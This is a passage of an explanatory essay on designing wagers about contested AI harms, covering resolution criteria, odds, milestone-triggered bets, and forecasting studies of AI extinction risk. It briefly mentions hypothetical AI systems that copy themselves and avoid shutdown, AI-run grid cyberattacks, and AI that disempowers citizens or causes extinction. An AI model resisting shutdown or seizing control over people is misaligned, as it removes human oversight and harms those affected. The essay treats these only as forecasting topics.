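# Designing bets on contested AI harms: conditions, milestones and timing

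## What a bet on AI harm consists of

A bet on AI harm is an agreement between people who disagree about whether artificial intelligence will cause a stated harm, such as mass unemployment, a destructive cyberattack or human extinction. Each side puts up money, and the side whose prediction comes true collects it. Researchers, economists and writers have made such bets with one another since at least 2017. Most are difficult to set up because the event has never happened before, and the two sides must define it in advance while they are still arguing about it.

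### The parts and the odds

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson starts with the simplest case. John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. They don't entirely trust each other, so they put the bet in writing and each give $5 to Frank, whom they both trust. On Tuesday, Frank gives the $10 to the winner.

A bet about AI has the same parts but takes many more words to write. In an invented example, Ana expects an AI system to knock out part of a power grid and Ben doubts it. Their *claim*, the sentence they disagree about, is "AI will cause a major blackout by the end of 2029." The *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide who has won. For Ana to win, a cyberattack must cut power to at least a million American customers for 24 hours, and a published federal investigation must conclude that an AI system carried out the intrusion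 without a person directing each step. The *deadline*, the date by which the event must have happened, is 31 December 2029. Ana and Ben also need to agree beforehand whether the finding counts if the blackout happens in December 2029 but the investigators don't publish until 2031.

The *stakes* are what each bettor can lose, $200 for Ana and $800 for Ben, and the *odds* are the ratio between them, 1 to 4. *Payment* covers who holds the money until the bet is settled, who gets the interest and when the winner is paid. The *adjudicator* is the person or panel that decides whether the resolution criteria are met.

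The odds contain a probability. The *implied probability* of a bet is the chance of the event at which the odds favour neither side:

implied probability = stake of the side betting on the event ÷ total pot

For Ana and Ben that is 200 ÷ (200 + 800), or 20%. Let p be Ana's probability of the blackout. She gains $800 with probability p and loses $200 with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain in dollars is 800p − 200(1 − p) = 1,000p − 200, which is positive only when p is above 0.2. Ben's gains and losses are the reverse of Ana's, so he expects to gain only when his own probability is below 0.2. If both are betting to make money, an onlooker can infer that 20% lies between their beliefs, but not whether Ana thinks the chance is 25% or 90%.

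### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a test for whether a set of criteria is clear enough to use. Ronald Howard, who worked out the idea in the 1980s, imagined a clairvoyant who could see every future newspaper and instrument reading but had no judgment. The criteria pass if this person could say whether the event happened without asking what the words mean. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the house rules of a large public forecasting site, include the test and credit it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. One of the site's examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant could not tell which of an AI's goals its creators had supplied.

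The clairvoyant couldn't settle the claim "AI will harm workers", even knowing every payslip and dismissal letter for the next hundred years, because it doesn't specify which workers, how many of them, or what counts as harm. It's unclear whether the claim would be true if translators lost half their income while electricians did better than ever, or if a warehouse employee kept her job but software now timed her every movement. The claim also has no deadline, so it can never be proved false, because the harm could always come later. Even a milder verb than "harm" can cause the same trouble. "Will Waymo expand to London?", an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, has no definite answer. Waymo might announce a London service, get permission to test its cars there some months later, and carry its first customer months after that, and any of the three could count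 as expanding.

The causal part of the claim is even harder to settle. "AI harmed these workers" means that they would have been better off without it, and no future newspaper will report what would have happened without AI. Bettors can get around this by naming someone whose published finding will count, as Ana and Ben did with their federal investigators. The clairvoyant can read that finding, and it settles the bet even if the investigators are wrong.

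For claims that fail the test, Metaculus recommends a series of specific, testable propositions. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its position as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Similarly, "AI will harm workers" could become "the official US unemployment rate will exceed 10% in some month before January 2030". The clairvoyant could answer that immediately, but an ordinary recession unrelated to AI would also make the answer yes. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research group Rethink Priorities, calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording diverges from its intent in this way. The article accepts a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing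 the parties care about, if it gives substantial information about that thing.

So clarity and relevance trade off against each other, and most of the work in designing a bet on AI harm is getting enough of both.

### What makes a harm contested

People can disagree about whether an AI harm will happen, whether AI would be the cause, and whether the result would count as harm. Ana and Ben disagree about whether it will happen, which is the kind of disagreement that bets handle best. Suppose instead that two economists both expect hiring of young graduates to fall, but one blames AI and the other blames interest rates. They have nothing to bet on if the criteria mention only hiring, so they need terms about *attribution*, the finding that AI and not something else was responsible. Two other people might agree that AI will do most paid work by some date, but one considers that a catastrophe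 and the other welcomes it. Statistics can't settle their disagreement, so they can only stipulate what counts as harm.

Two well-known wagers from outside AI show how much this matters. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on whether the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years, using price as a proxy for scarcity. Simon won. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered him another bet on a new set of indicators, and he refused. The second part of *Care to Wager Again?*, a two-part appraisal of that offer, reports that Ehrlich and Schneider would have been ahead over the first decade on the indicators that could be measured directly. But Simon had other indicators in mind, so losing on theirs would probably have done little to settle the larger disagreement.

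Before drafting anything, each side can describe a world in which they lose the bet under the proposed criteria and ask whether they would then concede the argument too. If they wouldn't, the wording doesn't capture what the two sides disagree about.

### Private bets, markets and platform questions

Ana and Ben have a private bet. They choose the wording and the adjudicator, and each risks the other not paying. In a *prediction market*, many people trade on the same claim. In Hanson's version, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, since exactly one coupon will pay. Holders then trade the coupons, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. A trader who doesn't want to wait for the outcome can sell, but Ana would have to find someone to take over her side.

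On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities instead of betting against an opponent, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Because strangers rely on the wording, the rules are stricter than most friends would bother with. Question writers must define their terms and consider what happens if a data source stops publishing. Only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and Metaculus rejects any that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it judges the question important enough. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, the headline may not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria beneath it. Ana and Ben's bet would have broken that rule, because the headline "AI will cause a major blackout" covers much more than their criteria do. For example, an AI scheduling error that blacked out Texas would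 not count.

Metaculus also discourages questions that would give someone with a large enough stake in the answer a reason to do harm, except where the public interest is clear. Hanson calls this problem moral hazard and thinks it is rare enough to handle by limiting how much different people may stake on the risky claims. It hardly arises in a $1,000 bet between two people, but it might in a large anonymous market on whether an AI-run cyberattack will succeed.

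### The case for betting

The argument is old. Hanson quotes a challenge from around 1651 in which chemical physicians, shut out of the British medical schools, proposed to divide several hundred poor patients by lot between themselves and the established doctors and count the funerals. Each side was to deposit 300 florins. Hanson similarly complains that modern academia rewards people for telling a good story, whereas a bet rewards them for being right.

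Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, gave the best-known short statement of the case in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). The forecaster Nate Silver had offered a bet to a critic of his election model, and the public editor of the New York Times disapproved because it made him look partisan. Tabarrok answered that a bet at the right odds shows the opposite. Silver's model made Obama the favorite at between 3 and 4 to 1, and at those odds Silver should have been willing to let a coin toss decide which side he took, whereas someone who talks loosely expects to lose money by betting.

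The more useful benefit of a bet on AI harm probably comes before any money changes hands. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek's point that a writer can convey an attitude to a position without ever making a definite criticism, and that agreeing on the terms of a bet prevents this. Both sides have to specify the period, the size of the effect, and who will decide the outcome. Sometimes they then find that they never disagreed. A signed bet also leaves a dated record that neither side can quietly revise. Several readers valued this when the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a wager about AI and the American economy in 2026, and one of them didn't care how much money was at stake, if any.

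How much a bet reveals about sincerity is less certain. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made dozens of bets, argued at Econlib (2010) that if a couple of hundred dollars meant nothing to well-paid academics, they would bet readily, and in his experience they hardly ever do. He concluded that people fear for their reputations as well as their $100. But Scott Sumner, also writing at Econlib, in December 2024, gave reasons other than doubt for declining bets: small winnings aren't worth the aggravation, strangers may not pay, and a large stake would be his wife's money too. Accepting a bet can also mislead. Tabarrok describes how the economics blogger Noah Smith bet against two people who each thought he was an idiot, after arranging the bets so that he could not lose.

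### The case against

Some critics object to the betting norm more than to any particular bet. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on the blog, feared that expecting scholars to bet would become a tax upon ideas. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then won't back down under constructive criticism. Hanson similarly distinguishes offering an interesting idea from insisting that it is true. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't answer the practical objections to betting.

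Disputes over definitions are the most common of these. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear how to settle the bet, because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" could each be read in different ways, and the parties ended up choosing an arbiter. "Caused by AI" will be harder to define than "restaurant". Some beliefs can't be turned into an ordinary bet at all. Rohit Krishnan argues at Strange Loop Canon that this is true for a person who expects AI to kill everyone suddenly and without warning. Any bet on extinction, with or without warning, also needs unusual payment terms.

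Another complaint is that bets favour the wealthy. Hanson concedes, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, that an offer to bet breaks the pretence that money has no bearing on whose claims an audience accepts. He had earlier answered that rich people who use their wealth carelessly in a market will lose it to better-informed traders, but a private bet has no such traders. If $800 is a week's pay for Ben and two months' rent for Ana, he can pressure her into accepting poor odds or staying silent, whatever the evidence. Keeping the stakes small helps, and it weakens the bet only a little if Caplan is right that much of a bet's effect comes from reputation.

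Long waits are also a bigger problem for private bets. Hanson points out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time, whereas Ana's $200 is tied up until the bet is settled. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that, for the largest risks, feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find, so neither waiting nor substituting a quicker question fully solves the problem.

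The strongest objection to such bets is that the result may prove little about who was right. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the Ehrlich–Simon bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich, who lost the real bet, would have won 61.2% of the 98 replays. Those periods overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 98 separate tests, and an earlier check cited in the same paper found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and the century as a whole. In both analyses, the winner depended heavily on the starting year. Losers also tend to put the result down to luck. After the climate scientist James Hansen won a $100 bet about record warmth within six months, his opponent told the environmental writer Donella Meadows, "I think he lucked out," and did not change his mind.

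Some arithmetic shows how far he was right. Suppose Ana gives the blackout a 30% chance and Ben gives it 5%, and an onlooker starts out thinking either forecast is equally likely to be the better one. If the blackout happens, the onlooker should become about 86% confident in Ana's forecast, because she gave the blackout six times the probability Ben did. If 2029 ends without a blackout, Ben wins Ana's $200, but the onlooker's confidence in his forecast should rise only to about 58%, because he gave that outcome a 95% chance and Ana gave it 70%, a ratio of 1.36. Ten questions on unrelated harms, none of which occurred, would raise the ratio to about 21 to 1 if the two forecasts were the same each time, but bets on AI harm are seldom unrelated, because most of them depend on how fast the same few systems improve.

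## Choosing between a date and a capability milestone

Ana and Ben's blackout bet has a deadline of 31 December 2029, and if the power stays on until then, Ben collects her $200. He could win because no AI system was able to carry out the attack, or because several were but the utilities fixed their networks before anyone tried. Ana would learn something different in each case, but the bet pays the same.

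The alternative is to bet on what happens in a period that starts when AI reaches a *capability milestone*, a stated and checkable ability.

### The links of a harm forecast

For AI to cause a harm by some date, it has to be able to do whatever causes the harm. The ability then has to spread from the laboratory to people who use it, or to places where it can do damage. The use has to lead to harm. And whatever society does about it, from a software patch to an international treaty, has to fail or come too late. The probability of the harm is the product of these links:

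P(harm by the deadline) = P(capability arrives) × P(it spreads, if it arrives) × P(harm begins, if it spreads) × P(the response fails, if harm begins)

Every step has to finish before the deadline. The probability of each step should be conditional on the earlier ones, because the steps affect one another. A capability that arrives suddenly gives regulators less time than one that develops over ten years, so someone who expects a sudden arrival should probably expect a worse regulatory response too.

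A single number for the product hides which links a person doubts. Somebody who gives each of the four links 70% ends up at 24%, but so does somebody who gives three of them 95% and the remaining one 28%. The second person's doubt may be almost entirely about whether companies will adopt the technology. A dated bet tests all the links at once, so the doubter wins if any link fails to hold by the deadline, and doesn't have to say which. A doubter who thought AI would never be able to run a cyberattack would still win if AI became able to but a new security law stopped it.

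### Equal forecasts for opposite reasons

Suppose Ana and Ben now hold different beliefs than before. The capability is now an AI system breaking into a utility's control network, unaided, in a supervised test. The harm is still a million-customer blackout. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2030, but because she trusts the utilities, she sees only a 10% chance of a blackout within two years of its arrival. Ben thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving by the same deadline, but if it does, he puts the chance of a blackout within two years at 80%.

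Suppose Ana sees an 80% chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance that, if it does, an AI-caused blackout follows within two years. Ben's estimates are 10% and 80%. If the blackout can happen only in those two years, and neither expects the capability to arrive in 2031 or 2032 if it hasn't by the end of 2030, each puts the chance of a blackout by the end of 2032 at 8% (0.8 × 0.1). No odds on a dated bet would let both expect to gain, even though they disagree about how likely the capability is and how likely it is to lead to a blackout.

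| What happens | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Dated question | Bet that starts at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability by the end of 2030 | 20% | 90% | No harm | Void |
| Capability, but no blackout within two years | 72% | 2% | No harm | Ana wins |
| Capability, then a blackout within two years | 8% | 8% | Harm | Ben wins |

The dated question combines the two outcomes on which Ana and Ben differ most. A bet that starts at the milestone separates those outcomes. Ana's probability is then 10% and Ben's is 80%, which leaves a wide range of odds that both would accept.

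An onlooker who at first trusted the two forecasters equally would learn nothing about them from the dated question, because both gave each outcome the same probability. The same onlooker, tracking each link separately, should favour Ana by 36 to 1 if the capability arrives and no blackout follows, and Ben by 4.5 to 1 if the capability never arrives.

It is easier to make the opposite mistake of treating a disagreement about timing as one about whether AI is dangerous. Two people might both think that a capable system would have a 50% chance of causing a blackout, while one gives an 80% chance that the capability will arrive by 2030 and the other gives 10%. Their forecasts of a blackout by 2030 would then be 40% and 5%, so they could bet against each other despite agreeing about the danger. If the deadline passes without a blackout, the loser will say, correctly, that he was wrong only about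 the timing. They could have found out before betting that this was all they disagreed about.

### Writing the bet around a trigger

The milestone version has a standard form:

**Harm H within window W after trigger M, void if M has not occurred by the backstop date.**

The *trigger* is the event that starts the clock, here the successful test. The *window* is the period after it in which the harm must occur. If the trigger hasn't occurred by the *backstop date*, the bet is *void* and both sides take back their stakes. Ana and Ben's version would read: "An AI-caused blackout of at least a million American customers within 24 months after an AI system first breaks into a utility's control network unaided in a supervised test; void if no system has done so by 31 December 2030." They therefore know when they sign that the harm must occur by 31 December 2032 at the latest to count.

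Say they settle on an implied probability of 45%, with a pot of $1,000. Ben, who is betting on the blackout, stakes $450 and Ana stakes $550. Once the trigger occurs, each expects to gain $350 by their own estimate. Before then, Ben expects to gain only $35, a tenth of $350, because he thinks the bet will probably be void. Ana expects to gain $280.

The milestone can sit at a later link. Ana might have reached her 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that attackers get hold of such a system within the window, a 50% chance that they then use it on a grid, and a 40% chance that the utility's defences fail. If she and Ben disagree mainly about the defences, they could set the trigger at the first confirmed AI-run intrusion into a working utility, so that the bet is almost entirely about that link. But Ana gives such an intrusion only a 20% chance of happening (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). A later trigger makes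 the bet a more precise test of one link, but also more likely to be void.

Ana and Ben would need to talk to find the right link. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a forecaster borrow someone else's breakdown of a question and fill in their own probabilities. If Ana and Ben each did this with the other's chain, the link where their probabilities differed most would be the natural one to bet on. They might also discover a step that one of them had left out.

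### How long the window should be

The second link, spread, determines how long a window needs to be, and it is easy to forget. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander forecasts spread separately from the first link. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

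His reasons for expecting a long gap are mostly regulatory. He also points out that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. The main reason to expect a short gap is that AGI could do the work of adoption itself, since a company without an IT department could have the AI set itself up.

A person who reads only the first estimate might offer Alexander 3-to-1 odds on a collapse in office employment by the end of 2027. That would be a fair test of somebody who believed there was no diffusion gap. The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to assume that the date of AGI has no bearing on the length of the gap. With a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years, the chance of both is then 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. If both happen, AI is doing half of knowledge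 work by the end of 2030.

But 1/16 is a floor on the chance of reaching that point by the end of 2030, because there are other ways to get there. AGI could arrive in the middle of 2028 and take two years to spread. It could arrive in January 2027 and take three and a half. Neither case is among those that make up the 1/16, and both finish in time. The full probability adds up, over every possible arrival date t, the chance that AGI arrives at t multiplied by the chance that the gap is shorter than the time left:

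P(half of knowledge work by the end of 2030) = Σ P(AGI arrives at t) × P(gap < end of 2030 − t) ≥ 1/16

Alexander doesn't give enough detail to determine how much the other routes add. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates and gap lengths he names, the other routes bring the total to about 8%.

If the arrival date of AGI and the length of the gap are not independent, the chance of both early AGI and a short gap could be anything from zero to 25%. If AI speeds up its own development, AGI would arrive sooner and probably spread faster, which would raise the chance. But if AGI arrives in 2027, companies and regulators will have had little time to prepare, so the gap might be longer than if it arrives in 2040, which would lower the chance.

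If a bet's trigger is AGI as Alexander defines it, and the harm appears only after AI does half of knowledge work, these figures imply that he would give the harm at most a one-in-four chance of appearing within three years and at most an even chance within ten, however bad he thought it would eventually be. A short window therefore mostly tests the speed of adoption, so the dispute between deBoer and Alexander over three years or ten is about more than patience. A long window is fairer to someone who expects the harm, but the bet takes longer to settle. With a ten-year window and a backstop date in 2034, by which Alexander gives AGI only an even chance, the bet would stay open until 2044.

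In a footnote, he also conditions his forecasts on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Elsewhere in the post, he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop AI. A dated bet that used his numbers without these conditions would therefore give the doubter an extra way to win. The parties could agree that a pause voids the bet, or they could let the bet stand and adjust the odds. If they disagree about whether society will respond in time, they should let it stand, because a pause would be one such response.

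### A market that starts at a milestone

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a question for the prediction-market site Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, that has most features of a milestone-triggered bet. The trigger occurs when AI systems' share of gross world product passes the share that goes to human labour. The window is 24 months, and if every human dies within it, the question resolves as not applicable, Manifold's version of void.

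The question is about the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone soon after its creation unless there are breakthroughs in safety. A dated bet would be a poor test of that view, since Yudkowsky could be right about the danger but wrong about the year. Barnett's trigger doesn't depend on the year, so someone who expects an automated economy in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both trade on the same question.

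Traders, however, are betting on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. If people are still alive after the trigger, the market pays out on an unambiguous public statement from him, and one copy of the page shows traders giving this a 46% chance. That figure isn't a probability of survival, because the market counts only the outcomes in which someone is left to make the admission. A trader could be almost certain of extinction and still pay 46% or more. A bet on survival itself would need criteria specifying how many people must be alive at the end of the 24 months, and a way to pay the side expecting extinction beforehand.

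The wording creates two problems for anyone copying the design. It sets no backstop date, so if AI's share of income never passes labour's, the question stays open indefinitely. The trigger also comes very late. AI must already have spread through most of the world economy before the clock starts, and some people who fear extinction don't expect humanity to survive that long. Astral Codex Ten gives a median of four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for the diffusion gap. On those estimates, the systems Yudkowsky fears could well exist before the economy is mostly automated. If one of them killed everyone in that interval, the trigger would never have occurred.

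### The case for a date

A date is certain to arrive, so both sides know when the bet will be settled, and nobody has to decide whether a milestone has been passed. This matters a lot in a field where people have argued for decades about what intelligence is. A date also prevents endless postponement. If Ben predicts only that disaster will follow "true AGI", he can say after each year without a disaster that the current systems aren't it. A backstop date limits how long he can do this but only returns Ana's money, whereas a deadline makes him pay if the disaster hasn't happened by then.

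Bets with dates are also more useful for planning. A city deciding how to protect its water supply for the next five years needs the probability of an attack in those five years, which combines the probabilities of every step leading to one. Knowing that an attack is very likely if a certain capability arrives doesn't help the city much unless it also knows when the capability will arrive.

The weakness of a date is that the result can depend heavily on which one the bettors pick. The Simon–Ehrlich wager is the best-studied example. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each and compared inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 with those in September 1990. The loser would pay the change in the value of the whole basket. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different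 decades* (2025), all five prices fell and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. But nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper than in 1980, and both would have been more expensive if the bet had ended a year earlier.

The decade was also unusual. Kiel and colleagues replayed the bet over 98 ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them, but that 1980 to 1990 was among his 15 worst. The journal version of their paper, published in 2010, used one more year of data and reached almost the same result, with Ehrlich winning 61.6% of 99 periods, according to the blog post *Was Julian Simon just lucky* (2021). The post adds that a large recession around the time of settlement probably helped Simon, and recessions have little to do with whether the world is running out of metals.

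Other reruns reached different totals. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* measured prices in the hours a blue-collar worker would need to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon wins 54.2% of the time. The winner of a single bet can therefore depend on the years chosen, and who wins most often across many periods can depend on how prices are measured.

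A deadline longer than ten years would not have settled the matter by itself, even though both men were making claims about the long run. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data article, blames the short deadline and thinks a century of nearly flat prices, despite enormous growth in production, favours Simon. But when Kiel and colleagues reran the bet over 25-year periods, Ehrlich won 59.0% of them, about the same share as before. His average gain over those periods was 13.8%, or roughly half a percent a year, a very small trend to find among such volatile prices.

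Who would have won the rematch that Simon refused also depends on its end date. Ehrlich and Schneider would have been ahead after the first decade, but the result moved towards Simon when the researchers who appraised the offer extended it to the most recent data, as Bryan Caplan reports in *Truth Serum* on Bet On It.

Parties to a bet on AI can split the stake over several deadlines, so that a single recession or delayed product launch is less likely to decide the whole bet. Instead of staking $1,000 on 2030, they could stake $200 on each year from 2028 to 2032. The five results will be closely related, so they aren't separate tests. The parties can also use a yearly average instead of one month's figure. Simon and Ehrlich's bet had a fixed date, but their agreement also included what Human Progress calls a "war clause".

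### How little a near date can settle

Bettors who disagree about extinction by 2100 will usually want a bet that resolves sooner. They can bet on whether an event that would change at least one side's mind will happen by 2030. Such a question is called a *crux*. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried to find good cruxes for the dispute over AI and extinction.

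Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on video calls and proposed cruxes to one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

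Both groups' forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their forecasts to change. Each side could summarise the other's case well, which suggests that misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement.

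For the median pair of participants, who stood 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best crux questions resolving by 2030 would be expected to close about 1.2 points of the gap, or about 5%. This figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely they are, so one particular answer could have a larger effect. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects, which most people would think of betting on, were not strong cruxes.

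Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about how long it would take to get from there to AI far beyond people at everything, whether such systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would replace people as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. A bet on what AI can do by 2030 comes too early to test most of these disagreements.

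Both groups thought it would be highly informative to see whether their peers changed their minds over time. This makes Barnett's odd decision to bet on an admission seem more sensible. But a person can refuse to admit anything, and a bet on their opinion gives them a reason to refuse.

The study was small, and the two groups differed in more than their views on AI, since one consisted mostly of professional-standard forecasters and the other of specialists. A version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Many of its questions won't resolve until 2030, but an earlier tournament by the same institute, held in 2022 with 169 people, hints at what to expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well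 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If the two groups also do equally well on the 2030 questions, the results will give little support to either side of the argument about 2100.

### Trees of conditional questions

Another of the institute's projects, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, tried to find better questions by asking for them in sequence. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers asked each person for an event that would noticeably change their forecast of extinction, then for a later event that would change it further if the first had happened, and so on up to 2100. The answers form a *conditional tree*, which shows how much each event raises or lowers the chance of the next. This is the same idea as a chain of triggers, with a probability on each.

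The interviewers had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but they soon found that these years didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, so they let participants choose their own. Two bettors have the same problem with any fixed date. One may expect everything important to have happened a decade before 2050, while the other may think that 2050 is too early for anything to have started.

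The team wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each would be. The measure they used, the *value of information*, is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. In an invented example, Ana gives extinction a 20% chance. A spectacular event would raise her forecast to 60%, but she gives it only a 1% chance of happening, and its absence would lower her forecast to about 19.6%. Her expected change is 0.8 percentage points. A less dramatic event would raise her forecast only to 30%, but she gives it a 40% chance, and its absence would lower her forecast to 13.3%. Her expected change is 8 points, so the question about the less dramatic event is ten times as useful to her, even though the spectacular one sounds more worth betting on.

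Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative near-term question was about "administrative disempowerment". It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for over a year. This question provided 3.55% of the information a forecaster could get from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The most informative of the popular platform questions provided 0.28%.

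A good question is much better than an ordinary one but still leaves nearly all of the uncertainty. The comparison also depends on only eight people, some of whom spent no more than a minute on their forecasts. The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. Two bettors who differ in the same way may need two questions, because an event that would persuade one of them might mean little to the other.

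The public can forecast on parts of the tree. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) contains the extinction question, four of the indicators, and four conditional pairs in which people forecast extinction with and without each indicator. A Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, has a separate price for each condition. Private bettors could use these conditions as possible triggers and compare the forecasts with their own.

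### What a milestone costs

Void bets are the most predictable drawback. In the example above, Ben believes there is a 90% chance the capability won't arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, he will get his stake back but no credit for being right about the thing he was most confident of.

Ana and Ben can fix this by adding a second, dated bet on the milestone itself. Ana bets that the capability will arrive by the end of 2030, again at an implied probability of 45% and with a $1,000 pot. If it doesn't arrive, Ben wins $450 from her on the dated bet and the conditional bet is void. If it arrives and there is no blackout, Ana wins both bets and gains $1,000. If it arrives and the blackout follows, Ana gains $550 on the dated bet and loses $550 on the conditional bet, so they both break even. That seems about right, since each of them was badly wrong about one link, and this is also the only outcome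 to which they gave the same probability. The dated bet tests when AI will be capable and the conditional bet tests what it will do, so together they leave a usable record whatever happens.

Disputes over the trigger are harder to account for in the odds. In August 2026 Vasco Grilo, replying to *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, wrote that he could see "post-AGI" as already achieved or as never achieved, depending on the definition. Even when both sides agree that a milestone has been passed, a dispute over when it was passed can decide the bet. Suppose a company announces in March 2029 that its system has broken into a utility's network in a supervised test. Outside evaluators confirm a similar result in January 2030, and the blackout comes in November 2031. If the 24-month window opened with the announcement, it closed in March 2031 and Ana has won. If it opened with the confirmation,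 it was still open at the time of the blackout and Ben has won. Neither of them is likely to be neutral by then about when the test succeeded, so the wording of the milestone has to specify whether the test, its publication or its confirmation starts the window.

The harm may also come before the milestone. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance that there will be a "warning shot" before AI passes the point of no return. A warning shot here means an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did. A bet that started only at the point of no return would miss such a disaster, even if it was the harm the bettor had warned about.

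Before they sign, Ana and Ben need to agree on what happens if an AI system blacks out a million homes before any system has passed the supervised test. Such an attack would demonstrate the capability more convincingly than a test would. They could agree that it counts as both the trigger and the harm, so that Ben wins immediately. But he should expect worse odds in return, because he would also win on blackouts that the original terms didn't count. The rule shouldn't cover every early blackout, though. If the AI had only helped a person write a convincing email to an engineer, who then gave away his password, no system would have demonstrated the capability they were betting on. They could then let the bet continue unchanged, and Ana would probably insist on that.

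## Defining the harm and tying it to AI

In most bets on AI harm, the damage is easier to agree on than the cause. If an email written with AI's help leads to a blackout, Ana and Ben will agree on how many homes lost power, but Ben will say AI caused the blackout and Ana will say a criminal did. Before they sign, the bettors have to define what counts as damage and what counts as AI causing it, and their definition of the damage can affect whether anyone ever establishes the cause.

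### Ways to define the harm

Harm is easiest to check when it is defined by a numerical threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars. In early 2025 the site's forecasters gave such an event a 75% chance. That forecast is hard to interpret because either kind of harm counts. A software malfunction can lose a billion dollars without hurting anyone, so a bettor who is worried about deaths needs a separate bet on deaths.

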